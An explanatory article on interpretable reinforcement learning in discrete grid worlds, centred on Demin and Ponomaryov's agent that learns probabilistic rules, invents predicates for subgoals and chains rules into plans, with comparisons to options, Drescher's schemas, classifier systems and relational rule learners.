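# Interpretable-by-design reinforcement learning with discovered subgoal hierarchies in discrete environments

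## Reinforcement learning in discrete worlds and two ways to make it readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and sees the result, and it gradually comes to favour actions that lead to good results. Many of the best-known systems store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, which are long lists of numbers that mean little to a person. Interpretable-by-design reinforcement learning studies agents that instead keep their knowledge in readable form, as rules about what each action does, plans built from those rules, and a hierarchy of intermediate goals that the agent discovers itself. Researchers usually test such agents in grid worlds, which are small artificial environments made of square cells.

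### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each action. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

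Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use a grid world of four rooms connected by single-cell hallways. Each cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. The reward is +1 for reaching a goal cell and zero otherwise.

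A policy is a mapping from the agent's situation to the action it takes, or to a probability for each action. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes the agent prefer short routes. Sutton and colleagues set it to 0.9 in the four rooms, so a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

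An environment is discrete when its states and actions are separate items that one could in principle list, and time advances in steps. A robot arm is continuous, since its joints can take any angle in a range. Discreteness makes it easier to learn readable rules, because these are built from statements, called predicates, such as "an item of type 1 is to the right". In a discrete environment, such a statement is either true or false, with no threshold to choose. Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, argue that many commercial problems are also discrete. Their example is a sales funnel, where a firm wants to know which steps in its dealings with a customer lead to a purchase.

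### Storing a policy and storing a world model

Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning methods, shows how little an agent needs to store. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state and action, its current estimate of the return that follows from taking a in s. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

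The bracket is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the entry. Suppose an entry is 0, α is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the action brings no reward but leads to a cell whose best action is worth 1. The new entry is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Over many steps, these updates spread value backwards from the goal. The policy is to take the action with the highest number in the current row.

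The finished Q-table ranks the actions in every cell but does not record where any action leads. An agent with only this table is model-free. A model-based agent also has a world model, learned or given, of how actions change the environment, so it can plan by working out the consequences of several actions before taking any of them. If the goal moves, the world model remains valid and the agent can plan again, whereas the Q-table was fitted to the old goal.

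The division is less sharp than those names suggest. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, including multi-step ones, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers an approximate transition function from the agent's policy, and the approximation improves as the agent gets better or its goals become more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, although the recovered model is less accurate. Neither theorem covers a Q-table trained for a single goal, and a model that must be extracted by querying a policy on many tasks is not yet readable. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that "world model"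 now covers everything from video generators to learned simulators. For readability, the term is useful in its narrow sense of an explicit, stored account of what actions do.

### Subgoals and skills

Long tasks are hard for an agent that plans one step at a time. If reward comes only after several hundred correct moves, random exploration will almost never find it, and when it does, the agent can't easily tell which moves deserve the credit. Splitting the task into subgoals, or intermediate conditions to achieve, eases both problems. A subgoal is nearer than the final goal, so the agent reaches it sooner by chance and can trace success or failure to one part of the task. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, add that an agent can reuse a solution to one subtask in another task, and that planning in longer steps leaves fewer points at which errors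 in the world model can accumulate. They also note that subgoals can make behavior more readable, since an onlooker can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" more easily than the forces at a robot's joints. However, they caution that only some hierarchical agents behave in a way people can interpret.

A subgoal is a condition. A skill is a way of bringing one about. The definition that most of the field still uses comes from Sutton and colleagues, who call skills "options" and give each of them three parts:

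- a start condition I, the set of states in which the agent may begin the skill;
- a sub-policy π, which chooses actions while the skill is running;
- a stop condition β, which gives for every state the probability that the skill ends there.

For a door-opening skill, I contains the states with a door, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β ends the skill once the door is open. Single actions fit the same definition, as skills that always stop after one step, so an agent can choose among actions and skills together.

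In the four rooms, Sutton and colleagues wrote eight skills by hand, two per room, each leading from anywhere in the room to one of its two hallways. They then planned by value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each cell's value from the values of the cells the agent can reach from it. With single moves only, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per pass, so most of the grid was still at its initial value of zero after two passes. With the hallway skills, every cell had an accurate value after two passes. The goal in this case was itself a hallway, which favoured the skills. When they put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway skills alone could not reach it, but planning with both skills and single moves gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth pass.

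Skills can also do harm. Sutton and colleagues cite work in which adding skills slowed planning, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a hierarchy may take more data and computation than solving the task without one. They add that a badly matched hierarchy can limit the agent to poor behaviour, and give the example of a robot with a fixed door-opening skill facing a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The hallway skills worked because people who could see the whole map chose the hallways, an advantage that an agent discovering its own subgoals lacks.

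### What there is to read, and two ways of reading it

A person examining an agent may want to know what its world model predicts each action will do, which subgoals it is pursuing, or why it took a particular action, such as turning right. An agent can be interpretable in one of these respects but not another. For example, a robot may follow a readable list of subgoals while an opaque neural network moves its legs. An agent with a simple world model may still choose its actions by searching through thousands of imagined futures, more than a person could reasonably retrace.

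*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and divides the field a little differently, into explanations of a whole policy, of a particular sequence of interactions, and of a single action. Readable world models and skill hierarchies both fall under the whole policy in that scheme. They are worth separating when studying discovered subgoals, because an agent can have an accurate model of the world and still choose poor subgoals.

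"Interpretable" has no agreed definition. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose one that can be tested in practice, under which an explanation should make sense to non-experts and ultimately let them predict what the model will do.

There are two broad ways to make an agent's policy readable. The first is to make the agent interpretable by construction, so that it computes its decisions from the same rules, tree or program that a person reads. For example, Demin and Ponomaryov's agent plans with rules such as "if an item of type 1 is to the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front". The second is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the policy after training. One common method records the actions a trained neural network takes in many states, then fits a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no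 questions) to imitate them. The tree is a surrogate policy. It may disagree with the network in some states, and its fidelity is the rate at which the two agree.

Saulières lists 10 works that train a decision tree directly as the agent's policy and 17 that fit one afterwards as a surrogate for a network. Two such trees could be identical, so a reader can't tell which kind a tree is by looking at it. A mistake in a policy tree is a mistake in the agent's behaviour, while a mistake in a surrogate misleads only the reader, because the network still chooses the agent's actions. Researchers disagree over which approach serves people better.

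### The item-picking task

Demin and Ponomaryov test their agent on a task small enough to follow by hand. Items of types 1 to k lie at random positions on a rectangular grid, and the agent has to pick up an item of type k. Its only actions are turning left, turning right, and moving. It picks up an item automatically when it reaches one it is allowed to take. It can take a type 1 item straight away, but it can take an item of a later type i only after picking up one of type i−1. It can take each type only once per round. With k = 3, the agent must therefore collect a type 1, then a type 2, then a type 3, and nothing happens if it reaches a type 3 item too early.

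The agent has ten sensors. Nine of them cover the cell it stands on and the eight around it, and Demin and Ponomaryov name them relative to the way the agent is facing: Center, Front, Front Left, Front Right, Left, Right, Rear, Rear Left and Rear Right. Each gives the type of the item in its cell, or "empty", or "wall". The tenth, PickedUp, reports that the agent has picked something up at its current position, but not what it picked up. The designers describe the goal in terms of these sensors and supply no reward function. For k = 3, the description is Center(type3), PickedUp, which means that the agent is standing at a type 3 item and has just picked something up.

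The experiments used a 25 by 25 grid, so the sensors covered nine of its 625 cells. The value of k was 1, 2 or 3. When the agent picked up an item, another of the same type appeared at a random free position. Taking an item of type k erased the agent's record of earlier achievements, and it began again. Its score was the number of times it reached the goal in 1,000 actions.

Demin and Ponomaryov present the task as an abstraction of two older test problems. In the Taxi Domain, a driver must collect a passenger before going to the destination, and in the Multiple-Room Domain, an agent must pass through a series of doorways to reach the goal room. Their task is convenient because k sets the number of stages. It is also forgiving in one respect, because the agent never loses an item during a round and taking one item never rules out taking another.

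The task is difficult because no sensor shows what the agent collected earlier. At the moment of a pick-up, the agent can infer the type by combining PickedUp with Center, but both readings change as soon as it moves on. Saulières calls this kind of setting a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent observes only part of the state.

When k = 3, an agent with a type 3 item directly in front of it achieves the goal by moving forward only if it has already collected a type 2. Otherwise, moving forward achieves nothing. The agent's ten readings can be the same in both cases, so the result of a pick-up looks random to it, even though turning and moving are perfectly reliable here, unlike in the four rooms. If the agent was carrying a type 2 on one in five of its past attempts, the rule "type 3 in front, move, goal reached" would have a probability of 0.2, and more experience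 of the same sort would not raise it.

The gap also affects the choice of action. When an agent has a type 2 item on its left and a type 3 item on its right, it should turn left if it has collected only a type 1 item, and right if it has also collected a type 2. A policy that maps current readings to a single action must get one of these cases wrong. An agent with such a policy may sometimes collect the items in the right order by chance, but it cannot do so reliably.

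A designer could fix this by adding a sensor for past pick-ups, but that would tell the agent in advance which events matter. Storing the entire history would also work in principle, but the description would grow with every step and soon become unreadable. Demin and Ponomaryov instead have the agent look for the few past events worth remembering and add a new predicate for each, called an invented predicate. For example, HasType2 becomes true when the agent reaches the condition Center(type2), PickedUp, and this condition is a subgoal. With HasType2 among its premises, the rule for taking a type 3 item no longer mixes two different situations, and its probability can rise to 1. Taking a type 2 item likewise depends on having taken a type 1 item, so for k = 3 the agent needs two subgoals, the first of which is a step toward the second. For k = 1 it needs no subgoals because it has nothing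 to remember.

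## Learning how the environment works as a list of rules

Demin and Ponomaryov's agent starts with a description of its goal but not of what its actions do. It first acts at random, for 100 steps in the experiment with one item type and 2,000 steps in the others, and stores every transition in a replay buffer. Four modules use this buffer. Environment Learning extracts rules about the effects of single actions, and Policy Learning joins them into rule chains that end in the goal. Subgoal Discovery adds invented predicates for past events worth remembering, and Action Planning picks the next action. The agent reruns the learning modules as the buffer grows, so new rules can include predicates it invented earlier. The other three modules depend on the rules from Environment Learning, so a bad rule can spoil a plan several steps later.

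### Environment rules and their probabilities

An environment rule has the form

S₁, A → S₂

The premise S₁ is a set of predicates, called conditions, that hold before the action A, and the conclusion S₂ is a set of predicates that hold afterwards. The rule "Right(type1), turn-right → Front(type1)" has one condition. Neither side has to describe the whole situation, and this rule mentions only two of the nine cells that the agent can sense.

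The probability of a rule is a ratio of two counts from the record:

p = (transitions where S₁ held, the agent took A, and S₂ followed) / (transitions where S₁ held and the agent took A)

If the agent has never taken A when S₁ held, the probability is undefined. Turning never fails in this environment, so the turning rule has a probability of 1 in any record where the agent has tried it.

Such a probability reflects the agent's past experience, which may not be typical. Demin and Ponomaryov give the example of an agent that starts in an area where items lie unusually close together. It may learn rules that don't hold elsewhere and keep preferring them for a long time, because each new transition changes the counts only slightly.

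### Probabilistic laws

A record of a few thousand transitions supports a huge number of rules, most of which include irrelevant conditions. Demin and Ponomaryov keep only the probabilistic laws, which are rules whose probability is strictly higher than that of every rule obtained by deleting conditions from their premise.

One example is the item-picking task with two item types, where the agent must collect a type 1 item before it can take a type 2 item. The counts below are invented. The record contains 1,000 moves, and 20 of them ended with the agent picking up a type 2 item. Every rule in the table has the action "move" and the conclusion "Center(type2), PickedUp".

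| Premise | Moves | Pick-ups | Probability | Law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front(type2) | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Front(type2), Left(empty) | 45 | 18 | 0.40 | No |
| Center(type1) | 60 | 5 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Center(type1), Front(type2) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Center(type1), Front(type2), Left(empty) | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | No |

When a type 2 item is in front of it, the agent picks the item up in 20 of 50 attempts, a probability of 0.40. Adding the condition that the cell on the left is empty leaves the probability unchanged, so the longer rule is not a law. Adding Center(type1) instead, which means the agent is standing on a type 1 item, raises the probability to 1. Under the task's rules, an agent that arrives at a type 1 item either takes it or has already taken one, so it is always ready for a type 2 item. This combined rule is a law because both shorter rules have lower probabilities, 0.40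 and 0.08.

The last rule in the table also has a probability of 1, but it is not a law, because deleting Left(empty) gives a shorter rule that is just as certain. No extension of a rule with probability 1 can be a law, since no probability can exceed 1.

A law does not have to be reliable. The first rule fails more often than it succeeds, but it still counts as a law and stays in the list beside the more specific law that contains it. A reader comparing the two can see that a type 2 item in front is sometimes enough for success, and which further condition makes success certain.

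### How the search works and what it misses

Demin and Ponomaryov call their general method Probabilistic Law Discovery. *Machine Learning with Probabilistic Law Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2023) describes its uses outside reinforcement learning, including classification and detecting anomalies in time series. Their reinforcement-learning version, Algorithm 1, takes the record and a single conclusion, and returns laws that lead to that conclusion. The agent so learns how to bring about its goal and the situations on the way to it, without trying to predict everything its actions might change.

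The algorithm has one main setting, the depth d, and works as follows:

1. For each action, it lists every premise with at most d conditions and keeps the rules that are laws.
2. From these it selects the laws whose premises are not contained in the premise of a longer law.
3. It extends each selected law by one condition, in every possible way, and keeps an extension only if it is also a law.
4. It extends the new laws in the same way, and stops when no extension produces another law.

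The algorithm first finds every law with up to d conditions by exhaustive search, then adds further conditions by hill climbing. In the example above, with d = 1, it would find Front(type2) at 0.40, add Center(type1) to reach 1, and stop.

Climbing fails when two conditions improve a rule only if both are added. Demin and Ponomaryov illustrate this with a law of four conditions. Adding a fifth lowers its probability, but adding a sixth as well raises it above that of every shorter rule. The algorithm discards the five-condition rule, so it never tries adding the sixth.

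Suppose a door opens when an odd number of its three switches are up. The first two switches are each up half the time and the third is up one time in five, all independently. Knowing the position of any one switch leaves the probability that the door opens at 0.5. If the first switch is up, learning that the second is also up lowers the probability to 0.2, because the door then opens only if the third is up. Learning instead that the third is up leaves it at 0.5. When all three are up, the door always opens. With d = 2, the algorithm rejects every pair of "up" conditions and never reaches the rule with all three, though it would find it with d = 3. It does find that the door opens when only the first switch is up, because "first up, second down" already gives a probability of 0.8, and it finds the matching rule for the second switch. These are two of the four ways to open the door. Both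 rules are correct and easy to read, but a reader can't tell from the list that two others are missing.

Demin and Ponomaryov justify the shortcut by assuming that informative descriptions usually involve a moderate number of conditions, and that laws tend to form sequences in which each is one condition longer than the last. This is plausible for item-picking, where the agent's ability to take an item depends on one or two past events, but less plausible for an environment with locks, codes or parity puzzles.

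### Why the search needs limits

A complete search is infeasible for large problems. Demin and Ponomaryov cite two results on the simplest case, finding the shortest rules that have probability 1. Kuznetsov showed in 2004 that there can be exponentially many such rules. Gunopulos and colleagues showed in 2003 that deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

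A simple example shows the first result. Suppose an action succeeded once, when 40 conditions all held, and failed 20 times. In the first failure only conditions 1 and 2 were missing, in the second only 3 and 4, and so on. A rule is certain on this record only if its premise excludes every failure, so it must include at least one condition from each pair. Choosing exactly one from each pair gives 2²⁰ rules, more than a million, each with 20 conditions. All of them are certain, and none would stay certain if a condition were removed. Even if a computer could list them all, the list would be too long for a person to read.

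Demin and Ponomaryov's 2023 paper puts the computation for the exhaustive first step at up to Nᵈ, where N is the number of predicates. With three item types, each of the nine location sensors has five possible readings, which gives 45 predicates, and PickedUp brings the total to 46. Nᵈ is then about 97,000 for d = 3 and about 4.5 million for d = 4. The search would be infeasible for a camera image cut into thousands of yes-or-no features, and the paper advises against using the method on images, audio or video.

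In the item-picking experiments, Demin and Ponomaryov set d to 3 and limited the search in four further ways:

- **Probability threshold, 0.1.** The algorithm drops laws with a lower probability. In the invented table, Center(type1) would go, at 0.08.
- **Confidence threshold, 0.9.** A statistical test removes rules with too little evidence, such as one that has a probability of 1 because the agent tried it once and it worked.
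- **Probability gain threshold, 0.1.** The algorithm stops extending a law if the last condition it added raised the probability by less than this.
- **Maximum number of sensor predicates, 1.** A premise can contain only one sensor reading, although it can also contain invented predicates.

The last setting matters most for judging the results. It rules out the law with both Center(type1) and Front(type2), so the agent can predict the pick-up reliably only after inventing a predicate for having collected a type 1 item. In the experiment with one item type, the agent invented no predicates, so each premise was a single sensor reading. With 28 possible readings and three actions, there were 84 candidate rules for each conclusion, few enough to check by hand. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether invented predicates help, but very little about how well the search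 works when many conditions interact.

Choosing the thresholds takes trial and error. The 2023 paper recommends setting them all to zero for the first run, then raising them if the number of rules grows too large. It also says that the time and memory a search will need are hard to predict. Each increase removes some true laws, so the completeness of the agent's account of its world depends partly on how long the person running the search is willing to wait.

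### Drescher's schemas

Agents that learn lists of conditions, actions and results are much older than Probabilistic Law Discovery. In *Made-up minds*, a doctoral thesis that became a book in 1991, Drescher (1989) built one based on Jean Piaget's theory of how infants learn. It stores knowledge as schemas, each made up of a context, an action, a result and a measure of how reliably the result follows.

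Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rewrote Drescher's program from his published descriptions and traced how it learns to grasp. The agent is a simulated body with one hand and a movable gaze in a 7 by 7 grid, with ten actions and about 140 on-or-off sensor items. It starts with a schema for the grasp action with no context or result. It finds from its statistics that a grasp sometimes leaves the hand holding something, so it creates a new schema with that result. This schema is unreliable because the hand often closes on nothing. The program then finds that the result follows more reliably when the hand is touching an object on its left, and creates a third schema with that touch as its context. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent similarly adds a condition that raises a rule's probability.

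Schemas built from on-or-off items are propositional: they treat each fact as a single unit and cannot refer to objects in general. Drescher's program also constructs "synthetic items" for conditions that no sensor detects. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) aimed to reproduce an infant's gradual discovery that objects still exist when out of sight. Synthetic items are much like invented predicates, since both let an agent take account of something it cannot currently perceive.

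The original program used more than 4,000 processors on a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. Ramstad's version ran on an ordinary workstation, and 20 test runs confirmed Drescher's main results. This check was useful because the learning in such a complex program might have depended on an unpublished detail of the code.

### Anticipatory classifier systems

Anticipatory classifier systems come from a separate tradition, which John Holland began in the 1970s with programs that evolve populations of rules. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Unold and Franczyk, 2026) describes the best-studied version, ACS2. Each rule has a condition, an action and an effect, and the system corrects its rules by comparing the expected effect with what happened. It can do this without any reward, so it can learn a map of a maze before the maze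 contains a goal.

According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), the symbol # in the effect of an ACS2 rule means that the corresponding part of the observation will not change. One rule can therefore cover an unchanged feature, whatever its value, whereas Demin and Ponomaryov's notation needs a separate rule for each value. However, # cannot express a relation between two objects.

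Unold and Franczyk tested three versions of ACS2 in Maze 6, a 9 by 9 grid. They measured knowledge as the share of possible transitions that at least one reliable rule predicted correctly. The standard version reached 85.4% after 2,000 learning trials. A version that stored past transitions and relearned from eight of them at every step passed 95% in 239 trials and reached 99.95%, with an average of about 382 rules, nearly all reliable. The third version also relabelled failed attempts as successes at reaching some other cell. It scored almost as high but needed around 3,000 rules or more, and in most settings fewer than half were reliable. A person could hardly work through that many rules, whereas 382 would be manageable with some effort.

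These systems have more trouble when actions have random effects. On FrozenLake, a 4 by 4 grid of slippery ice where a step often goes sideways, standard ACS2 reached the goal in about 46 of its 500 final attempts, and the best version with stored transitions in about 63. The version with relabelled goals did worse than the standard one, with between 30 and 36. Unold and Franczyk suggest that it treats a lucky slip as a real effect of the action. Demin and Ponomaryov's rules carry probabilities, which in principle suit such an environment better, but their item-picking task has no slipping and so does not test this.

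### Rules about objects and relations

Propositional rules are repetitive. When the agent in the item-picking task turns right, whatever was on its right is now in front, but the agent has to learn this separately for type 1 items, type 2 items, type 3 items, empty cells and walls. With eight surrounding cells and five possible readings for each, there are 40 such rules for turning right. A language with variables needs only eight rules, one for each cell, such as "Right(x), turn-right → Front(x)".

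Relations between objects make the problem worse. To describe which of ten blocks rests on which, a propositional language needs 90 predicates, one for each ordered pair, and for a hundred blocks it needs 9,900. Even then, the agent couldn't apply a rule about lifting block A off block B to lifting C off D. Demin and Ponomaryov (2023) expand relations into separate predicates like this and acknowledge that doing so is inefficient.

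Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, designed rules that use variables in place of specific objects. In one example, the action is to pick up a block X from the block Y it is resting on. If the hand is empty and Y is less than ten blocks high, the rule gives a 0.7 probability that X ends up in the hand and Y has nothing on top of it, a 0.1 probability that nothing changes, and a 0.2 probability of "noise". The same rule covers any pair of blocks, however many are on the table.

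The phrase "whatever block X is resting on" is a deictic reference, which identifies an object by its relation to the action instead of by name. Noise covers outcomes that are too rare or messy to describe, such as all the ways a tall stack can collapse. Anything a rule doesn't mention is assumed to stay the same, so a single rule predicts a complete next state unless the outcome is noise. By contrast, a rule in Demin and Ponomaryov's agent predicts only its conclusion.

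Earlier programs had some of these features. According to Pasula and colleagues, Oates and Cohen's 1996 program was the first to learn probabilistic planning rules, but the rules were propositional and each allowed only one outcome. In the same year, Benson's TRAIL system introduced deictic references and learned rules detailed enough to help fly a simulated aircraft. However, it could not represent every pattern of probabilities.

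Finding the best set of relational rules is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above, so Pasula and colleagues also use a greedy search. They score a set of rules by how well it predicts the recorded transitions, minus a penalty for its length. This is a looser standard than the definition of a law, because a condition that improves predictions only slightly may be left out to keep the rules short. One search step runs in the opposite direction to Algorithm 1. It takes a transition that no rule explains, writes a rule containing everything that was true at the time, and deletes conditions as long as the score improves.

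Their experiments separate the benefits of variables from those of the other features. In two artificial domains, one with a robot gripper and one with delivery trucks, rules with variables consistently needed less data than propositional rules to reach the same accuracy. Rules that could refer to objects only through variables and deictic references did better still for three of the four actions. The exception was an action in which a walker sometimes ends up at a random neighbouring place, an outcome that such rules cannot express efficiently.

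A harder test used simulated blocks with realistic physics, where stacks fell over and the gripper often missed. The agent's reward was the average height of the blocks, which was 9.2 if it did nothing and 16.2 when a person controlled the gripper. An agent planning with the full set of learned rules came close to the person. With rules that lacked either noise outcomes or concepts such as the height of a stack, it did no better than doing nothing. The full version learned those concepts itself, starting from little more than which object was resting on which. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* later adopted the same rule format, and its 2014 version includes an example rule for a robot trying to grab a ball that sits on a cube.

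Pasula and colleagues obtained these results with two advantages that Demin and Ponomaryov's agent lacks. They trained on randomly generated situations, about half of them chosen so that the action could have an effect, so their agent never had to explore to find informative ones. They also assumed that the agent could observe the complete state, which they call "a very strong, and ultimately indefensible assumption". This assumption is false in the item-picking task because the agent has no record of past pick-ups, and adding variables and relations over the objects in view would not provide one.

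## Chaining rules into plans and choosing an action

An environment rule predicts the effect of one action, so a single rule is little help when an item is two or three actions away. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent therefore joins its rules into rule chains, which its designers call policies. A rule chain is a sequence of situations and actions that ends in a goal. In this example, the actions are in braces:

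Right(type3) {turn-right} Front(type3) {move} Center(type3), PickedUp

An agent with a type 3 item on its right turns right to face the item, then moves forward and picks it up.

### Building chains backwards from the goal

Algorithm 2 builds the chains from the record of past transitions. It starts at the goal and works backwards:

1. It runs the rule search from Algorithm 1 with the goal as the conclusion. Each law it finds becomes a one-step chain, such as "Front(type3) {move} Center(type3), PickedUp".
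2. It takes the opening situation of each chain, here Front(type3), and searches for laws that lead to it.
3. It adds each of these laws to the front of the chain. "Right(type3), turn-right → Front(type3)" produces the two-step chain above.
4. It discards a new chain if a shorter one is at least as fit and starts from the same situation or a more general one.
5. It extends the remaining chains in the same way, until none are left or they reach a maximum length.

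The fitness of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its rules. Suppose turning right has always brought the item to the front, and moving forward has picked up a type 3 item in 60% of attempts. The two-step chain has a fitness of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If both rules also have HasType2 as a condition, moving forward always picks up the item and the fitness is 1 × 1 = 1.

The fourth step removes pointless detours. An agent facing an item could turn left, turn back, and then move. The algorithm drops this three-step chain because moving immediately is shorter and just as reliable. It keeps a longer chain if that chain is fitter. On slippery ice, for example, a direct step might succeed 60% of the time, while a detour of three steps that each succeed 95% of the time would have a fitness of about 0.86.

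Demin and Ponomaryov limited chains to four steps in their experiments. This is just enough for the item-picking task, because the agent can reach any of the eight cells around it in at most four actions. The cells diagonally behind it require all four. To reach the one at the rear left, the agent turns left, moves, turns left again and moves. They also set a fitness threshold of 0.5, and the algorithm stops extending a chain whose fitness is below it. If moving forward had picked up a type 3 item in only 20% of attempts, the agent would keep the one-step chain but have no plan for an item at its side.

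All the situations before the goal must contain the same invented predicates. A chain that begins with HasType2 therefore keeps it throughout, and a separate chain that ends in Center(type2), PickedUp covers collecting the type 2 item. This keeps chains short but would not suit tasks where the agent could lose an item on the way.

### Routes the agent never travelled

The agent must have experienced every step of a chain, but it need not have experienced them in sequence. For example, it might once have turned to face a type 3 item and then turned away, and another time found a type 3 item in front of it and moved forward. Algorithm 2 can join the turn towards the item with the move forward. Demin and Ponomaryov say this helps the agent learn from less experience.

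Other researchers call this recombination "stitching". Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested it on neural-network agents that carry boxes across a grid. In training, the agents moved boxes only between adjacent quarters of the grid. In the test, they had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, equivalent to two familiar trips in a row. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew. One difficulty was that an agent could carry one box onward while others were still in the middle quarter, creating arrangements it had never seen in training. Rule chains are less prone to this problem because a rule applies whenever its few conditions hold, whatever the rest of the grid looks like.

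However, leaving out the rest of the situation can make fitness misleading. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chain's true chance of success only if each step depends only on the situation written in the chain. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example where this condition fails. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4. If the agent's description merges 2a and 2b into a single state 2, the result of action a there depends on the agent's previous action.

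Suppose the agent has tried action a equally often in 2a and 2b. The rule "state 2, a → state 3" then has a probability of 0.5, so these two chains have the same fitness:

- 1 {a} 2 {a} 3 has a fitness of 0.5, but it always works.
- 1 {b} 2 {a} 3 has a fitness of 0.5, but it never works.

A reader who checked every rule against the record would find no mistake in either chain. According to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), learned state descriptions typically have no guarantee against this problem.

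Andersen and Konidaris (2017), in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations*, also multiply probabilities to estimate how likely a plan is to succeed, although their plans consist of skills instead of single actions. The calculation is simple when a skill ends in the same way wherever it starts, as walking to the kitchen does. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, so they split a skill into cases. For example, "open a door" becomes a separate skill for each door. Adding HasType2 to a rule has a similar effect. The agent searches for such predicates using frequency fitness, which counts complete attempts in the record, but it still uses the product of probabilities to choose its actions.

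### From chains to a single action

Before each action, the agent ranks the chains for its goal according to its current situation:

- If the sensor conditions at the start of a chain do not hold, its rank is 0.
- If they hold and the chain has no unmet subgoals, its rank is its fitness.
- If they hold but a subgoal is unmet, its rank is its fitness multiplied by the rank of the best chain for each subgoal it requires.

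The agent picks a chain with the highest rank. If that chain has no unmet subgoals, the agent takes the chain's first action. Otherwise it makes an unmet subgoal its temporary goal and ranks the chains for that subgoal, going down the hierarchy until it finds a chain it can start. If it finds none, it acts at random.

After this action, the agent ranks the chains again, so it may switch to a different chain before finishing the first. Nilsson proposed a similar scheme for robots in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*. A programmer writes a list of conditions and actions, working backwards from the goal, and the robot always performs the action beside the highest condition that is currently true. If a setback or a lucky accident changes which conditions are true, the robot moves down or up the list and continues from there. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent can adapt in the same way, but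 it learns its chains instead of relying on a programmer to write them.

Their pseudocode and flow chart differ in one common case. Suppose that k = 3, the agent has collected nothing, and the only item in view is of type 1. In the flow chart, the agent goes down to its lowest unmet subgoal and heads for the item. In the pseudocode, every chain for the main goal has a rank of 0 because no type 3 item is in view, so the agent acts at random without considering the subgoals. It would need all three types in view at once to start on a plan. An agent that senses only nearby cells would rarely see all three together, so the program behind the published results probably followed the flow chart.

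### One decision written out

Now suppose the agent has collected a type 1 item, and there is a type 2 item on its left and a type 3 item on its right. The pseudocode and the flow chart lead to the same action in this case. The table shows three of the agent's chains, using the 60% success rate from the earlier example.

| Chain | Goal | Unmet subgoal | Fitness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right(type3), HasType2 {turn-right} Front(type3), HasType2 {move} | Pick up type 3 | HasType2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
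| Right(type3) {turn-right} Front(type3) {move} | Pick up type 3 | None | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left(type2), HasType1 {turn-left} Front(type2), HasType1 {move} | Pick up type 2 | None | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

The best chain for the main goal requires HasType2, which is false. The agent therefore looks for a way to pick up a type 2 item, finds the chain in the bottom row, and turns left. Two rules support this action:

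- Left(type2), HasType1, turn-left → Front(type2), HasType1 (probability 1)
- Front(type2), HasType1, move → Center(type2), PickedUp (probability 1)

A reader can check both probabilities by counting transitions in the record, and can also easily work out what the agent would have done in a different situation. For example, if HasType2 had been true, the chain in the top row would have had no unmet subgoals, and the agent would have turned right.

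On its next turn, the agent moves forward and picks up the type 2 item. It is now ready to take the type 3 item, but that item is two cells behind it and out of view. The invented predicates record what the agent has collected, not where it has seen other items. Unless another type 3 item is nearby, no chain applies and the agent acts at random. To bring the item back into view in three actions, it would have to turn twice in the same direction and then move. If it chooses among its three available actions with equal probability, the chance of this is 2 in 27, or about 7%.

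### Random moves and ties

The trace shows why the agent is acting at random, but not why it turned left instead of right. These random moves have a large effect on performance. Demin and Ponomaryov found that the agent did well in "islands" with plenty of suitable items and poorly after clearing the area around it, because it then had to wander until it found more. They do not report what proportion of its actions were random.

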